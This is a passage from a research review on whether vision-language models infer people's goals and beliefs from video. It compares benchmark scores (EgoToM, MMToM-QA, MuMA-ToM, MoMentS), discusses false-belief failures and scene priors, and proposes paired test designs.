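The setting is also a poor guide when people in the same place have different roles. In an early example from 2020, the VisualCOMET project trained a small language model to describe what people in film stills intended, what had happened before and what would happen next. In one picture, a man puts a platter on a restaurant table. Given only the picture, the model recognised the restaurant but missed that he was serving the food. Given only a written description of the event and the place, it treated him as a guest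 who would ask for a menu. It inferred that he was a waiter only when it had both.

The researchers also measured how well the model picked the right inferences from 50 candidates. It scored 14.6% when it was given only the place, 32.0% when given only what the person was doing, and 33.1% when given both. The event descriptions were longer than the place names, which may explain part of the difference, but adding the place to the event raised the score by only 1.1 percentage points.

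Other people's actions can mislead newer models too. *EgoGapBench* (2026) tests whether models can choose an action from the camera wearer's viewpoint in scenes with several people. Adding a wrong answer that described an action someone in the scene was performing lowered accuracy much more than adding a random action. In one comparison, accuracy was 62.6% with the random action and 32.4% with the visible one, which the model chose 51.6% of the time. The model evidently recognized the action but did not attribute it to the right person, so the error comes more from subject-action binding than from the scene prior.

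Goals are even harder to infer from failed and abandoned attempts, because the result differs from the goal. If a man reaches for a jar and knocks it to the floor, the broken glass is little evidence of what he wanted. If he opens the fridge, looks inside and walks away, there is no result, yet the kitchen still suggests that he wanted to cook.

Models do use outcomes when they can see them. In *EgoIntent*, Pan, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked models to describe the purpose of short steps in first-person videos, normally cutting each clip just before the outcome. Showing the outcome raised the average score for the immediate goal by 7.81 points. Inferring the goal from the outcome helps when a step succeeds, but it would presumably mislead a model about the man and the jar.

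Some datasets contain such cases. The survey *Looking Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes one built from YouTube compilations of failures and another, FunQA, of humorous, creative and magic videos. People can't reliably infer an unusual goal from a few stills either. Those who saw only randomly chosen frames from FunQA got 86% of the answers wrong.

### Goals, beliefs and next actions in first-person video

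*EgoToM* (Li, Veerabadran and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on inferring goals from ordinary footage. It tests theory of mind, the ability to infer what others want, see and believe, and to predict their behaviour from it. The benchmark has 351 questions about goals, 334 about beliefs and 354 about next actions, based on 785 clips from Ego4D, a large collection of first-person recordings of daily life. Each question is about the camera wearer at a moment between two and a half and four and a half minutes into a clip.

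GPT-4 Turbo wrote the answers from people's written narrations of the videos. For the correct options, it read the whole narration, including what happened after the chosen moment. It then stated the camera wearer's goal, their next three actions and the belief that led to those actions. In the example it received, someone wants to sew a piece of cloth and believes the thread is too thick for the needle's eye. The person then picks up scissors, trims the thread and passes it through the needle.

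GPT-4 Turbo generated the wrong options from narration that ran only up to that moment. Wrong goals could be anything plausible, but wrong beliefs and actions had to fit the true goal. In the sewing example, a wrong belief might be that the thread is too short. Recognizing that the person is sewing doesn't help a model reject this option, because it fits sewing as well as the correct belief does. Choosing correctly requires tracking how far the task has progressed. In a clip of someone servicing a lawn mower, for instance, earlier footage of the person checking the oil makes it unlikely that they now believe the oil is low.

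The researchers removed questions that language models could answer reliably without the video, then checked the rest by hand. The scores below are approximate because Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) read them off the original charts while developing a method for raising such scores, which they describe in *Video-Only ToM*. "Everything so far" means the clip from its start to the moment in question.

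| Viewer | What they saw | Goal | Belief | Next actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Last 5 seconds | 89% | 71% | 77% |
| People | Last 30 seconds | 88% | 72% | 78% |
| VideoLLaMA2-72B | One frame | 83% | 54% | 47% |
| VideoLLaMA2-72B | Last 5 seconds | 85% | 50% | 45% |
| VideoLLaMA2-72B | Everything so far | 85% | 46% | 40% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | One frame | 78% | 50% | 41% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Last 5 seconds | 85% | 51% | 47% |
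| GPT-4 Turbo | Everything so far | 83% | 45% | 42% |
| CogVLM2 | One frame | 53% | 34% | 32% |
| CogVLM2 | Last 5 seconds | 77% | 42% | 41% |
| CogVLM2 | Everything so far | 73% | 39% | 36% |
| Guessing | Nothing | 33% | 25% | 25% |

Given enough context, most models scored 80% or more on goals, close to the human score of almost 90%. However, several of these were language models that received the narrations instead of the video. Of the five systems that received frames, only VideoLLaMA2-72B and GPT-4 Turbo passed 80%. The best score on beliefs was a little over 50%, compared with roughly 70% for people. On next actions, the best score was about the same or slightly lower, compared with roughly 77% for people.

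VideoLLaMA2-72B identified the goal almost as well from one frame as from the whole video, scoring only two points lower. But CogVLM2 scored 24 points higher when given the last five seconds instead of a single frame. The extra frames may have helped by showing movement, or just by showing more of the room and the objects.

The models often gave worse answers about beliefs and next actions when the clips were longer. Each model received the same number of frames however long the clip was, so when a clip covered everything so far, VideoLLaMA2-72B's eight frames were about 20 to 35 seconds apart. The frames then carried less information about the moment in question, so the worse answers don't show that earlier events are irrelevant to what someone believes.

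The human scores come from four people, all inside the company that built the benchmark, who answered about 225 questions across the three types. If the types were equally common, a score of 88% would have a margin of error of about seven points, even before allowing for differences between people. A gap of two or three points between people and models on goals therefore means little, but the gaps on beliefs and next actions are too large to dismiss in this way. Part of people's lead on next actions may have come from clips that ended after the next action had begun, which people may have noticed more often than the models did.

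Newer models show the same pattern. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a fairly small open model, scored 86.9% on goals but 35.6% on beliefs and 31.1% on next actions. Gemini 3 Flash reached 51.3% on beliefs and 55.6% on next actions.

### Smart glasses and still pictures

An assistant in smart glasses could be more useful if it inferred the wearer's goal before they asked for help. Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents*, tested this kind of inference with 3,477 recordings by 348 people. The participants followed scripts, so the researchers knew the goal of each recording. In one script, someone puts an object in a recycling bin and then stands in front of a different kind of object, and the goal is to look up whether the second object can be recycled.

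Models and people chose among four goals. When the three wrong goals were unrelated to the right one, people scored 97% and the best model 91%. When they were similar, people scored 93% and the best model 84%. The similar goals resembled the right one in wording but not in setting. For someone who wants to know how to train a dog to sit, they include looking up how to care for a tree and how to memorise information. A model could reject both just by recognising the dog.

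Models found it much harder to write the goal themselves than to choose it from a list of options. GPT-4.1 had the highest average score for written goals, 0.55, on a scale where a clearly relevant goal earns 1 and a borderline one earns 0.5. It scored 87.7% on the multiple-choice questions for the full set of recordings. The smallest Qwen model scored 71.5% with options and 0.25 without them. Options help so much because the same object can suggest more than one goal. A person looking at a flower, for example, might want to search for information about it or share a picture of it, so the model has to look for other evidence.

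*Vision Language Models See What You Want but Not What You See* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can infer people's intentions from still images. Its benchmark, IntentBench, has 100 questions, each with a single picture. (*OmniVideo-R1* (2026) describes a different IntentBench, which has 633 videos.) All 37 models tested beat the 25% expected from guessing, and the best, including GPT-4o, came close to the human score. So models can answer many questions about intentions without seeing anyone move.

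The same models did badly at working out how a group of cans looks to a doll facing it from another side. None scored above chance, and a model's score on one test barely predicted its score on the other. Gao and colleagues suggest that models may infer intentions from learned associations between surroundings and actions, without modelling another person's point of view. They acknowledge that pictures like those in IntentBench may be more common in training data than pictures of dolls looking at cans. The contrast is consistent with guessing from the setting, but other differences between the tests could also have produced it.

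### Do high scores show an understanding of goals?

The scores on *EgoToM* and IntentBench invite an argument along these lines:

1. Models answer questions about goals nearly as well as people do.
2. People answer such questions by working out what someone is trying to achieve from what that person does.
3. A model that matches people's scores probably answers in the same way.
4. Models therefore understand goals.

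The claim that models nearly match people holds mainly for multiple-choice questions. When Liu and colleagues asked for the goals in *EgoToM* without options, 75.5% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers were true, but only 20.2% were both true and informative. With three options, it chose the right goal 86.0% of the time. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 9.4% without options. For a clip of someone painting playground equipment, it answered that the video gave no information about future goals and only showed a person painting a bench. LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B answered that the person wanted to become a professional photographer, probably because the question had called the camera wearer a photographer. These errors suggest that the options help the models a lot, but not that the models guess from the place.

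It is also uncertain whether people rely on behaviour. They could identify most actions from the background alone in Aglinskas and Anzellotti's experiment, and might do equally well with goals. *EgoToM* has no human scores for a single frame. People can infer goals from movement alone, as they do with the coaxing triangles, but they may not need to when watching someone cook.

The argument is weakest where it infers from equal scores that the methods are the same. Suppose that in 85% of a test's clips, people do what is usual for the setting, and that the wrong options don't fit the setting. A model that always picks the usual goal would then score 85%, about the same as VideoLLaMA2-72B. A model that tracked every movement but sometimes misjudged its purpose could get the same score.

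Guessing from the setting would explain why some models need little more than a single frame, and why scores drop when all the options fit the same goal. But a model that understood goals could show both patterns. Besides the setting, a frame contains hands, tools and half-finished work, which are good evidence of what someone wants. Beliefs and next actions are more specific than goals, and people find them harder too.

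Some evidence also counts against the simplest version of the explanation. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the wrong answer options for the goal questions in *EgoToM* after reading what the person had done so far, so many of them probably suit the setting. In one example, viewers couldn't tell which goal was right from a frame of a wheat field and needed the earlier footage to see that the person was collecting and arranging bundles. However, the human reviewers allowed some wrong options that were obviously untrue, and the test has no condition that shows models only the setting, so it is unknown how many of the goal questions could be answered from the setting alone.

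### The same setting with different goals

A better test would keep the setting the same and change the goal. One clip might show a woman cooking in her kitchen, and another might show her packing to move in the same kitchen, with the same things on the counter. Both clips would have the same answer options. If a model got credit only for answering correctly on both clips, one that relied only on the kitchen would score zero, while random guessing among three goals would score about 11%.

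Such pairs would rule out the place as the source of the right answers, but not every static cue, since a frying pan or a sheet of newspaper could still reveal the goal. Testing models on a single frame would measure how much those objects reveal. A stricter test would use pairs in which the woman handles the same jar in both clips, taking it out to use in one and putting it away in the other, or pairs of successful and failed attempts. Zhu and colleagues' pairs of videos apply the same idea to actions.

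The steps in *EgoIntent* come close to such a control. Pan and colleagues divided 32 first-person videos into 3,014 steps of at most ten seconds, an average of 94 per video. The setting therefore often stays much the same while the immediate goal changes. Models had to describe the immediate goal, its role in the larger task and the likely next action. Another language model scored their answers from 0 to 100 against people's descriptions. In a diagnostic test, four models received 16 frames in order, the same frames shuffled, only the last frame or only the name of the scene.

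| Model | Ordered frames minus shuffled | Ordered frames minus last frame | Ordered frames minus scene name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Turbo | −0.31 | −1.36 | +40.96 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | +0.56 | −7.41 | +33.52 |
| Molmo2-8B | +2.38 | −2.70 | +34.73 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | +1.43 | −3.08 | +35.75 |

The name of the scene helped the models far less than the video did, so they weren't simply guessing from the kind of place. They also hardly used the order of the frames. Only Molmo2-8B benefited significantly from it, and every model except Doubao did significantly better with just the last frame. That frame comes right before the outcome and might show a hand about to grasp a paint bucket, which is a better clue to the immediate goal than the hallway is.

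The models were therefore using static cues other than the place, at least for goals that last a few seconds. But a word such as "kitchen" is a weaker cue than a picture of a particular kitchen with flour on the counter, so the comparison probably underestimates how much the setting can reveal. The comparison is also less informative about broader goals, such as cooking dinner, which the setting predicts better. Three people averaged 70.7 on a sample of the steps, compared with 53.8 for Doubao, the best model.

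Simulated households allow tighter control, because researchers can give a character different goals in similar rooms. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two tests, MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM, that use the simulator VirtualHome. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) reports that in simulated households GPT-4 scored 94% on one kind of belief question but lower on goals, the reverse of the pattern in *EgoToM*.

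Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy at inferring goals varies widely between tests. It scored 86.9% on the goal questions in *EgoToM*, but Liu and colleagues found that it scored only 29.3% on those in MMToM-QA when given eight frames and no text. Simulated rooms look unlike ordinary footage and eight frames may miss a good deal, but a model that saw nothing useful should still have scored about 50%, because each question has two options. Something must have drawn it towards the wrong goal. Some of these questions also depend on what the character believes. *Who Knows What* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-8B scored 1.3% on those involving an updated belief when asked directly.

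## Why beliefs cannot be read from the setting

A kitchen is a fairly good clue to what the people in it want, but a poor clue to what they believe. A woman cooking may think the salt is in the cupboard or on the table, depending on what she has seen, heard and done, and a picture of the room as it is now leaves out most of that history.

### Two clips with the same last frame

Suppose a woman hangs her keys on a hook in the hall. In one clip, she watches her flatmate move them to a drawer and then goes to fetch her coat. In another, the flatmate moves the keys while the woman is out of the room fetching her coat. Both clips end on the same frame, which shows her buttoning her coat with her back to the hook and the open drawer where the keys now are.

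In the first clip, she believes the keys are in the drawer, but in the second she believes they are on the hook. The second is a false belief, one that no longer matches the world because the person holding it missed a change.

A method that uses only the last frame receives the same input for both clips. If it always gives the same answer to the same input, it is wrong about at least one of them. If it guesses at random, it gets both right at most 25% of the time, as with UNSCENE's paired questions. A sharper image, a larger model or more knowledge about halls wouldn't change this. People may usually keep their keys on hooks, but that is equally true in both clips, so the method can't use the scene prior to tell them apart.

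More frames help only if they include the moment when the clips differ. Suppose a system samples three frames, showing the woman next to the keys on the hook, the keys in the drawer while she is out, and the woman buttoning her coat. Both clips contain these frames in this order. The clips differ only in whether she is there during the second or so when the flatmate moves the keys.

To answer correctly, a model has to work out where the keys were when she last saw them:

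b(t) = s(τ)

Here b(t) is where she thinks the keys are at time t, s(τ) is where they were at time τ, and τ is the last moment up to t when she could see them. A model that reports s(t), where the keys are now, is right about her belief whenever she hasn't missed a change. Most people are right about where most things are, so this answer would usually be correct on ordinary videos.

Psychologists have therefore tested children on their understanding of false beliefs since 1983. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) describes the best-known version, in which Sally leaves a marble in a basket and goes out, and Anne moves it to a box. The child has to say where Sally will expect to find the marble when she returns.

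### When knowing who saw what is not enough

Such questions require tracking who saw what, but people also learn things without seeing them. The flatmate might call out that the keys are in the drawer. *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called PIP-ToM that keeps a separate record of what each person saw, heard or did.

Even a perfect record doesn't settle what someone thinks or wants. In one of Liao and colleagues' examples, Jessica tells Kevin to look for a magazine in the bedroom cabinet, and he finds nothing there. If Jessica thought the magazine was in the cabinet, she was trying to help and made a mistake, but if she thought it was on the table, she probably misled him on purpose. Kevin's record includes what she told him, but not whether he believed it. Gaps in a record also need careful reading. Kevin learns that the magazine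 isn't in a cabinet when he opens it and finds it empty, but he learns nothing about the contents of a cabinet he has never opened.

PIP-ToM therefore includes a relevance step, which adjusts the score of each possible answer according to how the entries in a person's record bear on it. With GPT-4o as the language model, the complete system was right on 84.3% of questions about whether someone was helping or hindering. It scored 84.7% without the separate records and 67.7% without the relevance step. On questions about what a person searching a home was looking for, the complete system scored 90.3%, against 76.0% without the records and 70.5% without the relevance step. Recording who had access to what therefore improved accuracy on the search questions by about 14 percentage points but made almost no difference to judgements about helping.

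A model can also recognise that someone was looking and still be wrong about what they saw. For example, a "6" on a table looks like a "9" from the other side. In control experiments on 24 models, *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that 90.4% of the time the models recognised that another person sees things differently, but they worked out what that person sees only 10.3% of the time.

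### Working back from actions to beliefs

*MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 134 videos of a simulated person searching a home for everyday objects. Each of the 600 questions had two options and came with a clip and a written description of the home's contents and the person's actions.

Some clips stop just as the person is about to open a container, and the question is about what the person believes is inside. If Elizabeth has been trying to get a bottle of wine and is about to open the fridge, she probably thinks there is wine inside, whether or not there is. In other clips, the person opens a container and closes it again without taking anything, and the question is about the goal. If Mary opens a cabinet that contains a bag of chips and then closes it, she is probably looking for something else.

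The table shows the scores on these questions. GPT-4V is a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, and BIP-ALM is Jin and colleagues' own method.

| Viewer | What they received | True belief | False belief | Goal after closing a container |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Video and text | 95.8% | 96.7% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4V | Video and text | 94.0% | 13.0% | 4.0% |
| BIP-ALM with LLaMA 2 | Video and text | 88.0% | 68.0% | 72.0% |
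| GPT-4 | Text only | 97.0% | 12.0% | 2.7% |
| People | Video only | 69.1% | 64.3% | 76.7% |
| GPT-4V | Video only | 64.0% | 34.0% | 48.0% |

Given the text, GPT-4V was right about nearly all the true beliefs and wrong about nearly all the false ones. A model that only reported whether the fridge contained wine would do the same. GPT-4 made these errors without video, so poor vision can't explain them.

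On the questions about closed containers, both models almost always chose the object inside. GPT-4V did far better without the text, even though it was then only guessing, so the list of the cabinet's contents must have led it to the wrong answer. A model that relies on the setting makes the same kind of error. It takes chips in the cabinet as a sign that Mary wants chips, and gives too little weight to her leaving them there.

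BIP-ALM infers a person's mental state from a record of actions. It first converts the video and text into a list of facts, such as "the apple is in the fridge", and a list of actions, such as "walk towards the kitchen". It then compares the two possible answers by working out how well each combination of goal and belief explains the actions:

P(g, b | s, a) ∝ P(g) P(b₀) ∏ₜ π(aₜ | g, bₜ) P(bₜ | bₜ₋₁, sₜ)

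Here g is the goal, b the belief, s the state of the home and a the actions. The factor π(aₜ | g, bₜ) is the probability that a person with goal g and belief bₜ would take action aₜ at step t. A language model trained on records of household activity estimates this probability. The last factor is the probability that the person would hold the belief, given what they believed before and what they could observe.

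Suppose the woman with the coat wants her keys and reaches for the hook. Say she is 16 times as likely to do this if she thinks the keys are on the hook as if she thinks they are in the drawer. If she was out of the room when the flatmate moved them, the odds that she still thinks they are on the hook might be 49 to 1 before she reaches, and her reaching raises them to 784 to 1. If she watched the flatmate move them, the odds start at 1 to 49 and rise only to 16 to 49, a probability of about 0.25. In that case she probably reached for another reason, perhaps to take her scarf.

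With video and text, BIP-ALM scored 76.7% overall, compared with 44.0% for GPT-4V and 93.0% for people. LLaMA 2, the small language model inside it, scored 50.3% by itself on the text. So a weak model did much better when a procedure specified what to calculate.

The large models have since improved at answering questions about beliefs. Liao and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 scored 98.0% on the belief questions in *MMToM-QA* but 49.7% on the goal questions, which is no better than guessing. The person's movements reveal the belief in these questions, since someone who wants wine and goes to open the fridge presumably thinks there is wine in it. A model can therefore answer without working out what the person saw earlier, so the high score doesn't show that GPT-5.4 could tell the two clips of the hall apart.

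### Helping, hindering and lying

The story of Jessica and Kevin comes from *MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2024), a test with 900 three-option questions about 225 simulated interactions between two people. Part of each story is in the video and part is in writing, either as a conversation or as a description of events that the video leaves out.

The questions cover beliefs about where things are, social goals (helping, hindering or acting independently) and beliefs about another person's goal. One variable often can't be determined without the others. If Sarah moves a book that David has just put on a desk, she may be hindering him, or she may think he wants it on the coffee table. So each question states the other variables (for instance, that Jessica knows what is in the cabinet) or pairs them up. The scores for GPT-5.4 come from Liao and colleagues.

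| Viewer | Location beliefs | Social goals | Beliefs about goals | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 94.4% | 87.1% | 93.5% |
| Llava 1.6 34B | 93.6% | 37.2% | 27.5% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.9% | 43.9% | 46.9% | 56.4% |
| GPT-4o | 67.9% | 39.6% | 44.4% | 50.6% |
| LIMP | 93.4% | 67.7% | 68.7% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.7% | 84.7% | 82.0% | 85.5% |

Llava came close to the human score on location beliefs but was near chance on the rest. Shi and colleagues found that most of the 2024 models could infer a person's belief when told that the person was helping, but struggled when told that the person was hindering. A model would show this pattern if it treated whatever people say as what they believe. If Mary tells John that the beer is on the coffee table, she thinks it is there if she is trying to help him, but somewhere else if she is trying to mislead him.

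LIMP, Shi and colleagues' method, extends BIP-ALM's approach to two people. Gemini 1.5 Pro lists the actions in the video, and GPT-4o uses the text to fill in missing details. GPT-4o then estimates how probable each action and remark would be under each hypothesis. Shi and colleagues observe that language models are better at writing a lie for a character who wants to hinder someone than at recognising a lie in a story. LIMP therefore uses their ability to write lies to help recognise them.

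Vision also caused errors. Models often couldn't identify a small or partly hidden object that someone picked up. LIMP used the text to raise the accuracy of the listed actions from 54.4% to 86.6%, but it couldn't correct invented actions. When someone only opened and closed the fridge, the vision model's output sometimes included taking something out. People usually take something out when they open a fridge, so this looks like an action-scene hallucination. It would lead to a wrong conclusion about what the person wanted or believed.

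### What the picture adds in short films

*MMToM-QA* and *MuMA-ToM* use simulated people with limited expressions, while *MoMentS* (Villa-Cueva, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses 168 short films with human actors. It has 2,335 four-option questions about intentions, desires, beliefs, knowledge, emotions, non-literal speech and "percepts", meaning what a character can see, hear or otherwise sense. One question is why a woman didn't protect herself from a man, and the answer is that he came up behind her and she didn't see him.

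Villa-Cueva and colleagues tested models with only the question and options, with a transcript of the dialogue added, and with both the transcript and 64 frames added. The scores with a transcript are for the scene the question is about, which lasts 42 seconds on average.

| Model | Question only | Transcript | Transcript and picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 40.1% | 45.6% | 52.0% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 36.3% | 45.4% | 51.8% |
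| LongVA-7B | 34.9% | 41.5% | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 36.1% | 38.4% | 44.3% |

The picture added three to about six points, and the transcript added two to nine. Most of each model's score could therefore have come from guesses based on the wording, even though the question writers had used a language model to find and replace easily guessed options. Larger models scored higher, and the picture raised LLaVA-Video-72B from 62.1% to 67.7% and InternVL2.5-78B from 52.2% to 61.5%. Three people, who had the picture and sound and saw each film from the beginning, averaged 86.3%.

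When the models also received each film from the beginning, the same 64 frames had to cover six and a half minutes on average, or about one every six seconds. A glance or a person leaving the room can easily fall between frames that far apart. With this longer context, the frames raised LLaVA-Video-72B's score by only 2.8 points and lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's by 3.3.

Beliefs and percepts were the hardest categories for the models with about seven billion parameters, as one would expect if the models failed to track who saw what. But many of the belief questions are about opinions, such as whether a woman thinks a man is aggressive, and opinions depend on more than what someone saw. It is also hard to say whether the models gain too little from the picture, because Villa-Cueva and colleagues didn't test people with only the transcript.

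### When the events are given in writing

Perhaps models recognize the events well enough but reason badly about minds. One way to test this is to give a model the events in writing. When Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4o a correct list of the actions in *MuMA-ToM*, it scored 53.2%, compared with 50.6% from the video. The list closed only 2.6 points of the 43-point gap between GPT-4o and people.

Low scores on *EgoToM* also suggest that beliefs cannot be read from the setting, since even the language models that read human-written narrations answered only about half of its belief questions correctly. But a narration that lists what the camera wearer did can leave out what they noticed, so those models may have lacked evidence as well.

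Liao and colleagues ran a more controlled test with 50 written stories. In each, a character sees an object in one place, and the object then moves to one of two other places. The character either sees the move or misses it, which gives four versions of every story. Given a complete list of events, GPT-4o named the object's real location every time. It was right only 57% of the time about where the character thought the object was, and it got all four versions right for just three of the 50 stories.

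PIP-ToM, with GPT-4o as its language model, got all four versions right for 48 stories. These stories have the same structure as the two clips of the hall. When Liao and colleagues removed PIP-ToM's separate records, it was right every time the character saw the move but only 22% of the time when the character missed it. In all 78 of those errors, it named the object's real location instead of where the character thought it was, even though it had access to every event. Similarly, according to *MindWorldBench* (2026), models that generate video often show characters acting on the true state of the world instead of on their own beliefs.

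These failures don't necessarily mean that language models can't reason about beliefs. Sahin and colleagues studied how Qwen2.5-14B solves simple written stories in which a character misses a change. They found that one group of attention heads (the parts of the network that gather information from other words) detects when a belief no longer matches the world, and a largely separate group in later layers retrieves the answer. The first group also detected when a photograph was out of date, and when a copied list in a computer program kept its old values after the original changed. The model seems to handle false beliefs partly with a general ability to detect outdated records.

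If a video-language model has a similar mechanism, it still needs evidence that the woman was out of the room when the keys moved. The ability is also fragile. Sahin and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 9% on stories generated to be difficult.

Some of what looks like poor reasoning about minds may be a failure to keep track of events. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) describes PDDL-Mind, in which a language model translates a story into formal states and actions, and fixed rules determine what each action changes. The formal record can also include who saw or heard each event. In Liao and colleagues' comparison, PDDL-Mind with GPT-4o scored 88.0% on a text version of *MuMA-ToM*, while GPT-4o alone scored 63.6% on the ordinary version. GPT-4o could apparently do most of the remaining reasoning once PDDL-Mind kept track of the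 facts.

### Beliefs that models represent but do not use

A model can also represent what someone believes but not use it when predicting what that person will do. Majumdar, Kögel and Bulling (2026) tested this in *CARD* with four small open models and a simulated grid with two gates. Two characters each hold a lever that keeps one gate open, while a third, the traveller, has to pass through both. A lever-holder should let go only after seeing the traveller pass.

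The researchers varied whether the traveller passed and whether the lever-holder was close enough to see it. They then asked whether the lever-holder saw the traveller pass, knew what had happened, and should let go now. They treated these as questions about belief, knowledge and intention.

The belief answers followed the state of the world. If the traveller had passed, the models tended to answer that the lever-holder had seen it, even when it happened out of sight. Accuracy on the belief questions was 79% to 100% when the character could see the event and 2% to 31% when it could not. The knowledge answers partly followed what the character could see. The intention answers followed neither, and in every version the models answered that a lever-holder should keep holding and that the traveller should go. This fixed expectation resembles a scene prior, but it comes from the character's role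 instead of the place.

Probes trained on the models' internal activity could nevertheless read the belief with 78% to 95% accuracy. To test whether the models used this signal, Majumdar and colleagues pushed it strongly in one direction and then the other. For one lever-holder, this changed between 15% and 41% of the belief answers, depending on the model, but at most 6% of the intention answers. None of 12 prompts made the intention answers depend on what the character had seen.

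The finding resembles Lee and colleagues' result with moving shapes, where the direction could be read inside the model but didn't reach its answer. The new finding is less conclusive because, instead of a belief, the probe may have detected the distance between the lever and the gate, which determines what the character can see. A model that misjudged how far characters can see would also answer belief questions wrongly, even if it reasoned soundly about minds. The models had about four to eight billion parameters, and Majumdar and colleagues don't claim that the result holds for larger models or real video.

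In the Director Task, models often identify what someone else can see and then ignore it. Some larger models make better use of this information when a question draws attention to it. *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose* (2026) found that asking this question changed the choices of six GPT models and Qwen3.8-27B, but not those of Grok 4.6.

### Strengthening the visual signal

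If models get beliefs wrong because they use the video too little, strengthening the visual signal should help. In *Video-Only ToM*, Liu and colleagues did this with VisionToM, a method that adjusts a model's attention heads while it processes a video, without changing the model's weights.

They first altered each video slightly, in a way calculated to make the model answer wrongly. They then measured how the activity of each attention head differed between the original and altered versions:

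δ = (1/S) Σᵢ (xᵢ⁺ − xᵢ⁻)

Here xᵢ⁺ is a head's activity for the original version of video i, xᵢ⁻ is its activity for the altered version, and S is the number of videos. The visual adjustment adds δ to the head's activity, which pushes it away from the state in which the model went wrong.

VisionToM also has a reasoning adjustment. To compute it, Liu and colleagues paired the same video with right and wrong answers. They clustered the activity for wrong answers and trained a small network for each cluster to predict the change that would bring that activity closer to the activity for the right answer. They applied the adjustments only to the heads that best distinguished the two versions of the video or right answers from wrong ones.

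They computed both adjustments from 30% of the *EgoToM* questions and tested them on the other 70%. As controls, they tried adjustments in random directions and reversed the real ones.

| Adjustment | LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B: goals | LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B: beliefs | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: goals | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5% | 38.9% | 86.9% | 35.6% |
| Visual only | 73.2% | 39.2% | 88.9% | 35.6% |
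| Reasoning only | 72.6% | 45.3% | 88.4% | 40.6% |
| Both | 74.5% | 45.3% | 88.9% | 42.0% |
| Random direction | 62.1% | 39.2% | 87.1% | 36.0% |
| Both reversed | 50.6% | 20.6% | 60.3% | 24.3% |

Random adjustments made almost no difference and reversed ones did a lot of harm, so the gains came from the particular directions that Liu and colleagues found. The visual adjustment raised LLaVA-NeXT-Video's score on goals by 11.7 points but its score on beliefs by only 0.3, and it didn't change Qwen's score on beliefs. Nearly all the improvement on beliefs came from the reasoning adjustment. VisionToM is therefore good evidence that LLaVA-NeXT-Video was using too little of the video to infer goals, but weak evidence that the same problem caused its errors about beliefs.

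This result doesn't rule out the visual explanation, because the adjustment can't restore a moment that fell between the sampled frames, which were at least six seconds apart.

It is also unclear how much the reasoning adjustment affects reasoning. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the right and wrong options in *EgoToM* from different parts of the narration, so the adjustment may have picked up differences in how the options were written. But the models also improved when they had to answer without options, which is evidence against that explanation. The share of belief answers that were both true and informative rose from 19.2% to 30.8% for LLaVA-NeXT-Video and from 23.7% to 27.9% for Qwen.

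An earlier attempt to help a model find the relevant evidence is hard to interpret. In *Through the Theory of Mind's Eye*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Video-ChatGPT to find the part of a video that a question was about. The model then scored 47.2% on Social-IQ 2.0, a test about social situations, compared with 39.6% after ordinary training on the test's questions. But Villa-Cueva and colleagues found that four newer models scored between 51% and 56% from the questions and options alone, so a higher score on the test may have little to do with the video.

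### Telling the two explanations apart

Some errors clearly fit one explanation. If a model reports that someone took food from a fridge they only opened and closed, or can't tell which object they picked up, its conclusions about that person's mind will rest on false evidence, however well it reasons. Poor reasoning is the better explanation when a model has all the events in writing and still assumes the character knows something only the reader knows. Poor reasoning also explains why the older models did so badly when someone was lying.

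The most common error about beliefs, answering with the true state of the world, can have several causes. Suppose a woman leaves the room, her flatmate moves her keys to the drawer, and the model answers that she thinks they are in the drawer. The model may have missed her leaving, noticed but ignored it, or used only the last frame. Asking where she was when the flatmate moved the keys would help to distinguish these cases, though the question also gives the model a clue that her whereabouts matter.

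A better test would present the same events as video, as an accurate record of actions, and as a description of the scene. The stories would come in pairs, like the two clips of the hall, and a model would get credit only for answering both correctly. The scene description would list the rooms, objects and clothes and where everything ended up, so it would be the same for both stories in a pair. A model's expected score from that description alone would be at most 25%.

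| Main weakness | Video | Action record | Scene description |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model loses events in the video | Low | High | At most 25% |
| The model reasons badly about beliefs | Low | Low | At most 25% |
| Neither | High | High | At most 25% |

The difference between a model's scores on the action record and on the video would measure what it loses by having to see the events. The difference between people's score on the record and the model's would measure how much worse the model reasons about those events. If a model usually gave the same answers from the video as from the scene description, it would probably be relying on the setting or the final state of the room.

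The record would have to state who entered, who left and which way each person faced, without stating what anyone saw or believed, since that would do part of the reasoning for the model. It would also have to include irrelevant events, because a record that mentioned only the keys and the woman's absence would be easier than the video, with someone having already picked out what mattered. *Beyond the Cartesian Illusion* (2026) uses a design that would suit this test, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro extracts evidence from first-person video and a separate language model infers the belief. Researchers could replace Gemini's output with a correct record and leave the rest unchanged.

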